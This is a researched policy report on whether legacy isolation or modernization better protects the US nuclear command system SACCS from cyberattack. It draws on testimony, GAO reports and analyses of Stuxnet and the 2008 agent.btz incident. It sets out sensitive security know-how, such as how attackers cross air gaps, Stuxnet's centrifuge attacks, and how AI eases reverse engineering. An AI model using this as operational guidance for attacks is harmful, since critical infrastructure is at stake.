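# Legacy Isolation and Networked Modernization in US Nuclear Command and Control: Which Is Safer from Cyberattack?

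## What was the floppy-disk system, and what changed in 2019?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) covers the people, equipment and procedures that warn the United States of an attack, help the president decide how to respond, and carry the president's orders to nuclear forces. Much of the equipment is old. The Strategic Automated Command and Control System (SACCS), an Air Force message network that dates in some form from 1963, used 8-inch floppy disks until June 2019. It became the best-known legacy system in the American nuclear forces. A legacy system is an old system still in service, usually on hardware or software that nobody makes or supports any more. Air Force officers started an argument by saying publicly that SACCS's age helped keep hackers out.

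*The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the five functions into which the Pentagon divides NC3. Situation monitoring means gathering and assessing information about friendly and hostile forces. Planning produces and revises the options for using nuclear weapons. Decision-making covers the review and consultation that take place when leaders consider using or moving the weapons. Force direction carries out the resulting orders, including orders to stop, and guards against unauthorized use. Force management is the routine work of assigning, training and maintaining the forces. More than 250 components perform these functions, including warning satellites, radars, ground and airborne command posts, and the landlines, radios and satellite links between them. The system grew program by program, without an overall design,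 and its last significant upgrade came in the 1980s.

NC3 has to meet what specialists call the "always/never" requirement. Nuclear forces must always be able to carry out a presidential launch order, whatever the conditions, and a launch or detonation must never happen by accident or without such an order. A message system must therefore deliver every valid order and reject every invalid one, so an attacker could do harm by blocking a real order or by getting a false one accepted.

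In computer security, a system's attack surface is the set of all points where an attacker could try to enter, alter or disrupt it. A system has an air gap if it has no connection to outside networks such as the internet. An air gap removes much of the attack surface, but the machines within the system can still be connected to each other. SACCS, for example, is itself a network with terminals at many bases.

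### What SACCS does

The fullest public description of SACCS is in *Information Technology* (2016), a report on aging federal computer systems by the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress. It describes SACCS as a dedicated system for transmitting, processing and displaying data. Nuclear commanders use it mainly to send and receive emergency action messages, the coded orders that go from a command center to nuclear forces. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Worldwide Joint Strategic Communications* (2019), a budget justification sent to Congress, SACCS also carries force direction messages, reports on the status of forces, and general information from U.S. Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for nuclear operations.

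The system's size depends on what one counts. GAO reported 175 users. Airforce Technology's *SACCS system*, an undated trade report, gave 93 active nodes, and the Air Force more recently said that 252 sites rely on the system's repair shop.

SACCS is one of several overlapping routes for the same orders, not the whole of NC3 or "the computer that launches the missiles". The Air Force's 2019 budget document describes it as the "primary non-survivable" means of receiving and passing on emergency action messages. This means it is a main route while the country's communications are intact, but planners do not count on it to outlast a nuclear attack. That would put it outside the "thin line", the minimum set of survivable links that must connect the president to the forces under any attack. The same budget line funds related systems, including separate terminals for emergency action messages (DIRECT),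 another transmission system for them (SEATS) and a secure telephone network. Command aircraft can also relay orders. The Air Force lists its own missiles, bombers, tankers and reconnaissance aircraft as SACCS users, but does not list submarines.

The system's central computers were IBM Series/1 machines, a 1970s design. Their programs were in assembly language, a low-level code that generally runs only on the make of computer it was written for. GAO put the capacity of the 8-inch disk, also from the 1970s, at 80 kilobytes and calculated that one modern flash drive could hold the contents of more than 3.2 million of them.

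The Air Force does not seem to have publicly described what the disks stored. The nearest hint is the Airforce Technology report on a $6.1 million contract for ITT Exelis to put modern data storage and memory into SACCS, with the aim of improving the "retrieval and verification of critical data". Computers of that generation often used floppy disks both to load programs and to store data, so the disks may have held either or both.

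### From the broadcast to the new storage

Most people first heard of the disks on 27 April 2014, when the CBS program *60 Minutes* broadcast a visit to the missile fields around Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming. The Air Force had allowed the filming to counter bad press about cheating and drug investigations at other missile bases. In an underground launch control center, the correspondent Lesley Stahl saw one of the computers that would receive a launch order and a large floppy disk used with it (CBS News, *Who's minding the nukes?*, transcript, 2014). The 23-year-old deputy on duty had never seen a floppy disk like it before joining the missile force.

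Stahl asked Major General Jack Weinstein, who had taken charge of all three missile bases the previous December, about this. He said the older systems provided "huge safety when it comes to some cyber issues". A few years earlier, he said, the force had analyzed its entire network, and cyber engineers had found the system extremely safe and secure. Stahl asked whether he meant that it was not on the internet, and he agreed. When she asked whether the engineers had advised keeping it that way, he said, "For right now, yes."

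Much of what people have since written about the subject comes from that exchange, which is thin evidence. A senior officer, in an interview meant to reassure, reported the result of a study that is not public. Weinstein did not name the engineers or describe their tests, and "our entire network" could mean the missile force's communications generally rather than SACCS. The advice also came with a time limit. Some of the old equipment in the capsule did not look like an asset. Crews told Stahl that they often could not hear each other on the analog telephones, and a crowbar propped open a huge protective door that had not closed for years because of a broken part.

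GAO's May 2016 report described SACCS equipment as being at the end of its useful life, with spare parts hard to find because they were obsolete. Defense officials told GAO that they would update the data storage, the terminals and some of the processors by 30 September 2017, the end of the fiscal year. Secure digital cards, the kind used in cameras, would replace the floppy disks. Officials also planned to replace the entire system by fiscal year 2020, at a cost of $60 million.

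The same report listed SACCS as 53 years old, counting from the start of the investment in 1963 to 2016. This has caused some confusion, because descriptions of a "1960s computer" guarding the missiles give the age of the investment rather than the hardware. GAO took the ages from the agencies and noted that individual components might be newer. For example, Compass, a Pentagon planning system also on the list, had a reported age of 52 years but ran on a Windows server from 2008. The Series/1 computers and floppy disks in SACCS cannot have been 53 years old in 2016, since neither existed before the 1970s.

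The Air Force took the disks out in June 2019, nearly two years later than planned. Defense reporter Valerie Insinna broke the news that October in *The US nuclear forces’ Dr. Strangelove-era messaging system finally got rid of...*. She interviewed Lieutenant Colonel Jason Rossi, commander of the 595th Strategic Communications Squadron, which runs SACCS from Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska. He described the new storage only as a "highly secure solid state digital storage solution", which may or may not mean the cards in the 2016 plan. In a widely quoted remark, he said, "You can't hack something that doesn't have an IP address." An IP address is the number other machines use to find a computer on a network that uses the Internet Protocol. Rossi also gave a different reason, that the system's age provided its security, but either reason could be wrong.

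The Washington Times (2019) went further than Weinstein or Rossi the next day, reporting that the computer "is considered unhackable because it predates the creation of the internet". The newspaper also repeated a 2016 comment by Werner Dahm, then chairman of the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board, who said that the military has to be able to certify that an adversary cannot take control of a weapon and that the weapon will work when called on. This is the always/never requirement from an engineer's perspective, and it probably helps explain why replacements arrive slowly.

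The old computers stayed in use after the disks were removed. Insinna could not establish whether the other upgrades promised for 2017 had happened. But in March 2020 Justin Oakes, an Air Force public affairs writer, described the core of the system in *New construction begins at Offutt, SACCS to receive new home* as an IBM Series/1 that had run without interruption in the same place for more than 40 years. Maintenance had not changed much either. Civilian specialists still repaired broken circuit boards, which technicians working on newer equipment would replace, and sometimes spent hours at a microscope replacing a single copper wire. Young airmen trained on modern networks had to learn how to solder.

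According to Insinna, Air Force programmers at Offutt constantly updated the system's software, rewriting old code to make it more modern and easier to maintain. Most of them worked on the programs and screens that missile crews and other users see. Rossi acknowledged recent enhancements for "speed or connectivity" but would not go into detail. Exelis had also supplied newer encryption equipment. The system that Rossi called old in 2019 therefore combined 1970s processors with new storage and a good deal of recent code, so an argument based on its age applies to only some of its parts.

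### SACCS since 2019

In late February 2020, workers began turning Building 500 at Offutt into a data center for SACCS. A photograph in O'Brien's *Building 500 prepped for SACCS mission* shows one of them cutting cables to remove an old server rack. Oakes reported that the center would have backup power, stronger physical security and hardening, and that the builders expected to finish by the end of the year. The move was also meant to make room for upgrades. The Air Force planned to bring commercial systems into SACCS and set up a new operations center to monitor and defend the network. Five months after his remark about IP addresses, Rossi warned that it was "dangerous to assume" his airmen could run commercial systems the way they ran the old ones. He said the defenses and the workforce would have to change as cyber threats changed.

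Public sources do not make clear whether the core has since moved into the new center. The system was certainly still in use in May 2022, when Tambri Cason, in *3-D printing solves maintenance issue*, described the squadron using it to send emergency action messages and rapidly retarget land-based missiles. The story was about a replacement part for SACCS equipment. A supplier had stopped making the red plastic cap that covers a fault light, and, according to a photo caption in Cason (2021), *3-D Printing*, the repair shop bought a printer to make its own.

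Plans to replace all of SACCS predate the new storage. The U.S. Air Force's *Worldwide Joint Strategic Communications* for fiscal 2016 listed the replacement as a new program because SACCS might stop working once the spare parts ran out. By February 2019, the Air Force planned to replace every component of the network with a Navy message system called NOVA and remove the central message server at Offutt. It called the replacement SACCS-R and expected full operation in the last quarter of fiscal 2023.

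That date passed. HigherGov's *Worldwide Joint Strategic Communications*, a commercial summary of the March 2024 budget request, lists SACCS-R as still in "technology maturation and risk reduction", an early phase due to end by June 2019 under the 2019 schedule. The summary also describes a planned move from time-division multiplexing, in which each channel gets a fixed, repeating slot on a line, to an IP-based network, which would route data between addresses over shared connections. That network need not connect to the public internet, but its machines would have IP addresses, and Rossi had singled out the lack of an IP address as the old system's protection.

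In its February 2019 budget document, eight months before Rossi spoke, the Air Force gave Congress a different account of the old equipment. It justified SACCS-R partly on security grounds, writing that the new equipment "mitigates cybersecurity issues" and that a replacement would keep the system secure against modern and future threats. Neither account is neutral, since the Air Force was asking for money and Rossi, a squadron commander, was partly defending the squadron's work. Neither came with public evidence, though both could be right if the old machines are hard to reach from outside and also hard to defend once someone has reached them.

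Budget records indicate that work on SACCS-R continues, but not how far it has progressed. According to HigherGov's figures, actual spending on the budget line that funds SACCS-R totaled about $125 million from fiscal 2016 through 2023, roughly twice GAO's 2016 figure for a full replacement. The comparison is rough because the line also pays for other NC3 work, including $15 million that Congress added in 2018 and 2019 for studies of the wider architecture. In its *FY 2027 President's Budget* (2026), released in April 2026, the Department of the Air Force requested $44.4 million for the line in fiscal 2027, up from $13.4 million in fiscal 2026. The forecast for fiscal 2027 had been $14.5 million two years earlier. That same April, Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara (2026) told Congress that the rebuilding of the nuclear forces extends to the whole command and communications architecture. The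 published table does not divide the $44.4 million among systems, so the increase could be for SACCS-R itself, for connecting it to Sentinel (the missile that is to replace the Minuteman III), or for something else on the same line.

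## What protects the old system: its age, its isolation or its simplicity?

People who call the old system safe because it is old usually treat four separate claims as one: it has no outside connection, few attackers know its hardware, its programs are small and simple enough to have few flaws, and its operators have had decades to find and fix the faults. Weinstein and Rossi both treated age and the lack of an internet connection as a single reason. Each claim applies to a different kind of attack, and some would be equally true of a new system built the same way.

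Matt Caylor, a lieutenant commander studying at the Air Command and Staff College, put the case more fully than either of them in *The Cyber Threat to Nuclear Deterrence* (2016). He argued that critics wrongly picture nuclear systems as a well-defended corporate network, when the weapons are not online. An intruder who got physical access would still face a proprietary design and several redundant communication paths, and people check one another at every stage from inspection to release. Caylor thought that an attack like Stuxnet, the worm that disabled centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program, would cost billions of dollars and so require a state's resources. In his view, that state could never be sure of disabling everything and would still have to fear retaliation. Little of this protection depends on age, since engineers can build redundancy and human checks into a new system too.

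### No outside connection

Most hacking starts remotely and depends on a connection to the target. The attacker uses that connection to find machines that respond, break in with a malicious message or a stolen password, and then send commands and take data out.

General John Hyten, then head of U.S. Strategic Command, cited both the system's age and its isolation when he testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 26 February 2019. When Senator Mike Rounds asked about weaknesses in nuclear command and control, including cyber threats, Hyten replied that one of the great things about the system being so old was that the cyber threats were "actually fairly minimal". Rounds then asked whether an hour ever passed without a challenge to the communications system. Hyten said his command saw thousands, if not millions, of attacks a day, but he counted any unknown activity trying to get into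 a network as an attack, even if it came from a curious person. He said the nuclear side was much more secure "because much of that is closed off to the world".

Hyten gave age as the reason in one answer and isolation in the next. His phrase "much of" implies that some of the nuclear side is not closed off. He was speaking in open session about all of NC3, not SACCS in particular, and he offered no test results.

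Isolation does not protect against an attack that needs no connection, such as one by an insider or through a tampered part. An isolated system can also still depend on outside power and communications. General Keith Alexander, who led both the National Security Agency and U.S. Cyber Command, named the power and communications grids as a concern at a March 2013 hearing, printed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense Authorization* (2015). He said backup generators and independent routes were available but made the mission much more complicated. An attacker who took down a grid might block a message without accessing the computers that sent it.

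### Old parts or an old layout?

Herbert Lin, a scholar of cyber policy at Stanford, separated age from isolation more carefully than the generals did. In *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* (2021), he accepted that the threat to the existing system was low but denied that the age of its components was the main reason. The military had modernized some components and connected the new ones to the old "point-to-point hardwired architecture", which Lin believed provided the protection.

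A point-to-point link is a dedicated connection between two fixed places that carries no other traffic. An intruder who gets onto one can try to attack the equipment at either end, but cannot reach a third machine just by entering its address. A shared network delivers data to any valid address unless added controls, such as firewalls, block it. A new computer on a dedicated line could therefore have fewer ways in than a 1970s computer on a shared network.

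What is known of SACCS fits this account. Rossi was still calling the system secure four months after the disks had gone, although its new storage, encryption equipment and code should have weakened it if its old parts had been protecting it. The system's age does explain its layout, because the designers had no internet to connect to. But the Air Force could keep the protection with new machines on dedicated lines, or lose it by connecting the old machines to a shared network.

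The Pentagon's advisers have treated age as a weakness that isolation can make up for. The Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013) recommended that the department isolate from its main global network any legacy system it could not maintain promptly. The board was writing about military computing in general, which it thought included many such systems.

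Lin did not list the newer components or cite a test of the layout, and his evidence that the threat is low is the opinion of senior officers, such as Hyten's testimony. He therefore explains Hyten's claim but does not independently confirm it. General Robert Kehler, who led Strategic Command before Hyten, was more cautious about how far the layout extends, telling the Senate Armed Services Committee in 2013 that the legacy system was point-to-point and hard-wired "in some cases". SACCS has also had a central message server at Offutt. If that server were compromised, dedicated lines would not stop it from sending bad messages down every line it serves, though whether other safeguards would catch them is not public.

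### Hardware that few attackers know

The claim about obscure hardware appeared in the press as soon as the 2014 broadcast made the disks famous. Defense One's *Nuclear arsenal finds security in 8-inch floppy disks* argued that a modern hacker would be unlikely to have much experience with an 8-inch floppy, and that the disks were too small to hold malware as sophisticated as Stuxnet.

The argument that malware would be too large for the old system was weak even then. Stuxnet was written for modern machines, and malware written for a machine with little memory can be small. The Defense Science Board noted that changing a single bit can have a major effect on how a system operates. In any case, the size limit presumably disappeared when the system moved to solid-state storage.

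Unfamiliarity is an obstacle to amateurs and to criminals with ready-made tools, but much less of one to a state. The board ranked attackers in six tiers. Those at the bottom exploit known vulnerabilities, those in the middle can discover new ones, and those in Tiers V and VI can spend years and billions of dollars creating vulnerabilities in otherwise strongly protected systems. It put only a few countries at the top, among them the United States, China and Russia. The foreign states in that group also have the most reason to interfere with American nuclear orders, and they have the resources to learn an old machine. IBM sold the Series/1 commercially and published manuals for it, though the Air Force's own programs and message formats are much harder to learn about.

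AI has recently weakened that kind of secrecy. A finished program consists of machine instructions, without most of the names and comments that explained its parts to programmers. Decompilation turns those instructions back into readable source code. Koebler's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026) reported in October that AI now did this so easily that a hobbyist community devoted to it was closing. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) described AI doing the same to games, Photoshop and even bank mainframes.

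*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) gives an idea of the effort involved. It describes how Heumann, with help from other enthusiasts, spent three months using AI agents to rebuild a popular first-person shooter. The agents processed more than 500 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. According to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*, the game was *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*, from 2009, and 83% of its functions now match the original byte for byte. Matching at this level helps explain the speed, because an agent can compile its guess, compare the result with the original and try again without waiting for a person to judge it.

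None of these reports mentions nuclear systems, so applying them to SACCS is an inference. An attacker with a copy of the SACCS software would probably need far less time and expertise to understand it than they would have a few years ago. Assembly language corresponds closely to machine instructions, so ordinary tools could recover the instructions, and AI would mainly help to work out their purpose. The work might go more slowly because AI models have probably been trained on much less Series/1 code than code for modern computers, and because the attacker would need a working machine or an accurate emulator to test anything.

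But an attacker would still need a copy of the software, which AI does not supply. The hobbyists started with games that anyone could buy, whereas the SACCS programs are on military machines with no public connection. Someone would have to steal them, perhaps through an insider or a contractor. Such a theft is plausible. The Defense Science Board wrote in 2013 that the Pentagon and its contractors had suffered "staggering losses of system design information", though it did not say that any of it came from NC3. The protection that obscurity provides now depends more on keeping the software secret, which requires isolation and trustworthy staff.

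### Small programs and long service

A program's small size is a better reason to think it is inherently safer. Many attacks exploit programming mistakes, and a shorter program has fewer places for mistakes and is easier to check in full. Lin quotes the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare, who said in 1980 that a designer can make software so simple that it obviously has no deficiencies, or so complicated that it has no obvious ones.

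Old and new software can differ enormously in size. An 80-kilobyte disk holds at most about 40,000 Series/1 instructions, since each takes at least two bytes. According to Lin, the F-35 fighter, which is to carry both nuclear and conventional bombs, has at least 8 million lines of code. The comparison is rough because a line of code is not the same as an instruction, and the Air Force has not published the size of the SACCS software or the number of disks it filled.

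A small program can still be hard to understand. Lin points out that modern programming languages let people write the same function in a simpler, more readable form. SACCS's assembly code spells out each step for the processor, so a reviewer may have trouble seeing what a short stretch of it is meant to do. Even a program with no mistakes would carry out a harmful instruction from someone with the right access.

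The only advantage that comes from the old system's age itself is its operating record. Lin observes that the system has never failed catastrophically and that its operators have spent decades correcting the problems that did arise. A replacement would need decades of service to build a similar record.

A long service record mostly protects against accidents. Everyday use exposes the faults that everyday conditions trigger, but an attacker looks for conditions that normal use never produces, and war would produce some of them too. Lin notes that nobody has tested the whole of NC3 from end to end in a real nuclear environment. The record also differs from part to part, since the Series/1 core has been in service for decades, while code that an airman rewrote last month has been in use for only a month.

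Familiar equipment can still fail unexpectedly. In 2010 an improperly installed circuit card cut launch crews in Wyoming off from 50 Minuteman missiles. Weinstein told CBS News that the crews lost "status monitoring" for a little under an hour, which he called serious but not dangerous. No attacker was involved, and the fault was in the missile force's own network, not SACCS.

Hyten told the Senate Armed Services Committee in 2019 that he had never lost connectivity with the nuclear force in his 27 months in command. That is good evidence of reliability but weaker evidence of security, because an intruder waiting for a crisis would avoid interrupting anything beforehand. Hyten also said that he could not "effectively explain" the system's performance, because its builders had put it together 50 years earlier from different kinds of pathways and structures. If its commander could not explain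 why it worked so well, outsiders have little basis for saying which of its features keeps it safe.

### How well has anyone checked?

Weinstein based his 2014 assurance on an analysis that the Air Force has not published. The best public evidence about testing, from 2013, is less reassuring.

After an 18-month study, the Defense Science Board reported in January 2013 that "most of the systems" in the nuclear deterrent had not had an end-to-end assessment against a Tier V or VI cyberattack. The board acknowledged that the Pentagon regularly evaluates the deterrent for reliability and readiness. A 2007 Air Force study had covered parts of the question for land-based missiles, but the board did not count it as a complete assessment. It called for immediate action to find out whether the deterrent would survive such an attack.

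The board reported that tests were missing, but it did not report a vulnerability in nuclear command and control. It did report that Pentagon test teams regularly defeated military systems in exercises using tools that anyone could download, but those results concerned the armed forces generally. The board also thought that no defense could be relied on against the most capable attackers, so even a thorough assessment could only have found weak spots to fix, not certified the system as safe.

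Two months later, on 12 March 2013, Senator Carl Levin read the finding to Kehler at the Senate Armed Services Committee. Kehler broadly agreed with it and called a comprehensive end-to-end review "homework for us to go and accomplish". He said that in the parts examined so far, he knew of no significant vulnerability that would concern him and none that would disconnect the president from the forces. He added, "We don't know what we don't know." Reviews were continuing at a faster pace, and a review of the Minuteman system had recently finished.

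Weinstein may have had that Minuteman review in mind when he spoke of "our entire network" a year later, or he may have meant the 2007 study. Nobody has confirmed either, but both fit his description of work done a few years earlier on the missile force. If he meant one of them, the best-known claim about the floppy disks is based on a study that covered only one part of the nuclear forces and may not have tested that part against the strongest attackers.

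According to Lin, Congress later used the defense authorization act for fiscal 2018 to require a yearly assessment of how well nuclear command and control would withstand cyberattack. The act for fiscal 2021 required a plan to address the problems the assessment had identified, including a way to defend the system and a body to oversee the work. Lin suggests that the first results may have worried Congress. The results are not public, so the problems could be minor or grave, and they may or may not involve SACCS. Still, the 2021 requirement is hard to reconcile with the idea that age and isolation were enough to protect the system.

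### The price of staying old

The Air Force has to keep the old equipment running, whatever security it provides. Colonel Carl Jones told CBS News in 2014 that many of the items in the launch capsules are no longer made. His people had to work out how to make replacements and then test them.

Skill is scarce at the SACCS repair shop. Insinna reported that airmen find the faulty components, but the Air Force hired civilians to do the soldering because airmen would need years of training to match them. Some of the civilians had worked in the shop for more than a decade. Rossi said that a few had memorized the circuits and could tell what was wrong with a part from its fault code, expertise he called "very hard to replace". The squadron also has trouble keeping its programmers interested, so it sends the most promising ones on short assignments to the Air Force's modern software centers.

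Shortages of expertise and spare parts are security problems as well as maintenance problems. If only a handful of people understand a component, few can check one another's work or quickly repair a newly discovered weakness. The AI tools that could help an attacker read old code might also help the Air Force document its own, though no public source describes it doing so. A breakdown caused by a missing part can also stop a valid order from getting through, as an attack could.

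Strategic Command's leaders have not argued for keeping the old system indefinitely. Hyten's successor, Admiral Charles Richard, told senators that the network was secure but that he had to get it out of "legacy modes of operation" to keep pace with the threat, according to ExecutiveGov's *STRATCOM Commander Adm. Charles Richard*. Hyten called the system "robust, resilient, and ancient" before a House committee and said that replacing a missile was easy compared with replacing the infrastructure around it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In the Senate testimony in which he praised the system's age, he also said that it would stop working in about a decade, around 2029.

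## Can an isolated nuclear system still be attacked?

A system with no outside connection still needs repairs, spare parts and new software, which people have to bring in. Most known ways across an air gap depend on this access. Someone may use a memory stick to copy a file from a connected computer to an isolated one. Technicians bring laptops and test equipment that they also use elsewhere. An insider can do damage on purpose, or carry in something harmful without knowing it. In a supply-chain attack, someone tampers with hardware, software or maintenance tools before they reach the system. Some supposedly isolated systems also have an outside connection that someone installed years ago and nobody has noticed since.

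Specialists have learned to distrust assurances that a network is isolated. Lin writes in *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* that organizations often describe their business networks as entirely separate from their critical ones when some link exists. Even where the gap is real, he adds, human carelessness often lets an adversary cross it.

### How Stuxnet got into Natanz

The best-documented case of malware reaching an isolated system is Stuxnet, a worm that attacked control systems with no internet connection at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Caylor used Stuxnet to gauge what an attack on nuclear systems would cost. Most accounts attribute the worm to the United States and Israel, though neither has acknowledged responsibility. Public knowledge of it comes mainly from people who analyzed its code, chiefly the security company Symantec and Ralph Langner, a specialist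 in industrial control systems.

Small industrial computers called controllers ran the centrifuges at Natanz, opening valves and setting motor speeds. Engineers program such controllers from ordinary Windows computers, which are often not connected to any network. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) suggests that the attackers infected a contractor or an insider, perhaps without that person's knowledge, and that a removable drive then carried the worm to a programming computer, but it calls this scenario speculation. Symantec had firmer evidence of where the later versions started, because each copy of the worm recorded the computers it had passed through. Symantec used 3,280 copies to trace about 12,000 infections back to five organizations, all with a presence in Iran, that the attackers had hit between June 2009 and May 2010.

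Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, is more confident that contractors carried the worm. In his account, the attackers bypassed the plant's firewalls by infecting the laptops and memory sticks of outside engineers, who then carried the worm past the guards. These engineers were skilled in their narrow specialties but bad at computer security.

Press reports describe a different carrier for an earlier version of Stuxnet. The Times of Israel's *Dutch mole planted infamous Stuxnet virus in Iran's nuclear program* recounts a 2019 Yahoo News report, based on four intelligence sources, that an Iranian engineer working for Dutch intelligence had brought the code into Natanz in 2007, at the request of the CIA and Israel's Mossad. According to Iran International's *New Revelations Shed More Light On Sabotage Of Iran Nuclear Program*, the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant later named the agent as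 Erik van Sabben, who had an Iranian wife and worked in Dubai for a company serving Iran's oil and gas industry. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *The Stuxnet Operation* describes the 2024 argument in the Netherlands over how much the Dutch services had known and whether they had properly informed ministers or parliament.

The two newspaper accounts disagree about who the agent was, but an agent and unwitting contractors could both have played a part at different times. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues found in *Stuxnet 0.5* that the oldest known version was in circulation by November 2007 and could spread only inside infected project files for the Siemens programming software, so somebody probably had to deliver it more or less by hand. The 2009 and 2010 versions copied themselves from machine to machine, and Langner takes the change as a sign that the attackers had lost direct access to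 the people who could carry the worm in.

### What the worm did, and what it cost

Stuxnet contained two attacks on the plant's IR-1 centrifuges. The IR-1 was an obsolete design that broke so often that Iran had built a system of valves to shut off failing machines while the others kept running. The older attack closed these valves so that gas pressure rose and strained the rotors, while it replayed 21 seconds of normal sensor readings to the control room in a loop.

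The later attack changed the rotors' speed, driving them from their normal 63,000 revolutions per minute up to 84,600 for 15 minutes. About a month later, it slowed them almost to a stop and brought them back up. Operators would have seen nothing odd on their screens because the worm had suspended the normal control program, which left the display showing its last value rather than a recording. Langner complains that almost every published account mixes up the two attacks.

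Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, used international inspectors' reports to estimate the damage. Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the largest number it had installed until then. They thought Stuxnet was a reasonable but unproven explanation. IR-1 centrifuges failed at rates of up to 10% a year anyway, a bad batch of parts could have had the same effect, and nobody could confirm that the plant used the motor equipment the code looked for. The head of Iran's atomic agency said that Iran had caught the virus before it did any harm, but days later Iran's president admitted to problems with "a limited number" of centrifuges.

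The losses did not stop production either. The Cato Institute, citing the inspectors, reports that Iran produced 80 kilograms of low-enriched uranium a month before the attack period and 120 during it. Those figures slightly overstate Iran's success, since Albright and colleagues found that the plant was running far below its design rate and later needed more raw material per kilogram of output. Langner estimated that the worm set the program back two years, but any such figure is uncertain because, as he conceded, nobody outside knew how many controllers it had infected.

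The operation needed extensive preparation. Symantec estimated that it took five to ten core developers about six months, plus testers and managers, and thought the attackers would first have needed the plant's design documents. The attackers also used digital certificates stolen from two companies to make the worm look legitimate. Langner argued that they must have tested the worm on a working copy of an IR-1 cascade filled with real uranium hexafluoride, because empty centrifuges respond differently. If the plant was the target, the attackers also knew things about its control equipment that the international inspectors did not. McDonald and colleagues date the start of development to November 2005 or earlier, about four years before the centrifuges broke.

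### Is Natanz a fair comparison?

The Stuxnet attack on Natanz refutes the simplest argument for isolation, that nobody can hack a machine without an internet connection. It also weakens the argument that small, well-checked programs are safer. Stuxnet exploited mistakes in Windows to spread, but Langner found that it exploited none in the controllers. It used features that the manufacturer had included on purpose, so even an error-free controller program would not have protected them.

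An air gap that an attacker can cross may still make the attack slower, less controllable and easier to notice. Because of the isolation, the attackers could not count on steering the worm once it was inside, so they had to build every function into it beforehand. They also could not remove it from an infected controller if they changed their minds. To cross the last gap, they let it copy itself freely, so it spread to about 100,000 computers around the world and researchers found it.

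SACCS also differs from Natanz as a target. Natanz ran Windows computers and Siemens products that anyone could buy and study. In *A Cyber Disagreement* (2014), an exchange of letters with Kello, the political scientist Jon Lindsay notes that the operators at Natanz kept default passwords and left publicly known flaws unpatched. A Windows worm cannot run on an IBM Series/1. An attacker would have to write each stage of the attack for a machine that few people can still program, and would have a harder time finding a contractor's laptop to carry the code in. This advantage shrinks with every commercial component that the Air Force adds to SACCS.

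The attackers at Natanz wanted to wear machines out quietly over months, in a plant whose staff expected breakages, whereas someone attacking nuclear command would more likely want to make a particular message fail, or a false one pass, at a particular moment in a crisis. Stuxnet's older attack was badly suited to that kind of timing. Langner judged it so elaborate that any change in the plant's configuration would have made it useless, and Iran did change the configuration. An attacker on nuclear command would also have to deal with the other routes that carry the same orders.

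Lindsay had already made the wider case for skepticism in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013). He argued that turning code into a weapon is so complicated that it mostly adds a little to the power of states that are already strong, while many other writers took Stuxnet as proof that the internet favors weak countries. In the 2014 letter he cited a reported $300 million that the Bush administration authorized for covert projects against Iran's nuclear program. The sum probably paid for more than Stuxnet, but it didn't include the staff, equipment and experience that the intelligence agencies already had. He also read the restraint of Stuxnet's makers as a sign that they feared discovery, even by defenders as lax as Iran's.

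His argument is persuasive about terrorists and small states but less so about Russia and China, which matter most here and can afford an operation like Stuxnet. The AI tools that now help hobbyists rebuild old programs would probably reduce the cost of programming such an attack, though not the cost of the spying or the test plant. Langner insisted that lesser attackers could copy Stuxnet's methods against ordinary industry, but he thought it unreasonable to expect such a sophisticated attack on a single high-value American target, "at least not in time of peace." Nuclear command also has to work in wartime, which his judgment doesn't cover.

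Scholars still disagree about how much cyber operations can achieve. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) reviews the dispute between Lennart Maschmeyer and Jason Healey. Maschmeyer holds that cyber operations usually disappoint because they must trade off speed, intensity and control. Healey replies that they have looked weak only because states have not yet been willing to use them for higher stakes. If Healey is right, their modest record so far is a poor guide to what an attack on nuclear command could achieve, because the stakes there would be very high.

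### The memory stick of 2008

In 2008, before Stuxnet became public, someone put an infected flash drive into a U.S. military laptop at a base in the Middle East, and a worm called agent.btz spread through U.S. Central Command's networks, including classified ones. William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense, said a person had used a thumb drive to move data from the unclassified network to the classified one. CHDS's *2008 Cyberattack on United States DoD* reproduces remarks in which he admitted that, until then, "we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated."

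*Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) reports that the worm was a variant of one Symantec had placed in its lowest risk category, yet the Pentagon spent nearly 14 months removing it and banned thumb drives for more than a year. General Kevin Chilton then ran Strategic Command, which was responsible for much of the military's network defense in addition to its nuclear role. He asked how many computers were on the network and still had no answer more than a month later.

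Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence service. Some of the officers who fought the worm told Shachtman they had never been able to establish that, and Lynn declined to give his evidence. It is also unclear whether the intruders stole anything. The classified networks had only very thin connections to the internet, which would have made it hard to get data out. Such limits protect orders less well than secrets, because a program can block or alter a message without sending anything back out.

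None of this involved SACCS. The affected networks were large and modern and had many Windows machines, so the episode is better evidence about the reliability of official assurances than about the security of older systems that use floppy disks. Senior officials had believed that their classified networks were out of reach until an ordinary worm infected them. Lynn later said that the Pentagon had realized it could not rely on "passive defenses and firewalls and software patches", according to *Lynn*, an article by the military's press service (Pellerin, 2010).

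### Reports of open connections in nuclear systems

The most serious public claims about American nuclear systems come from a 2017 New York Times essay by Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a leading scholar of nuclear command. Asharq Al-Awsat republished the essay as *Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked*.

Blair took a graver view than Weinstein of the 2010 circuit-card fault in Wyoming. He wrote that the crews could not have launched the 50 missiles on the president's order, or known whether an enemy was trying to launch them. He said officials thought for a while that hackers might have got through the firewalls.

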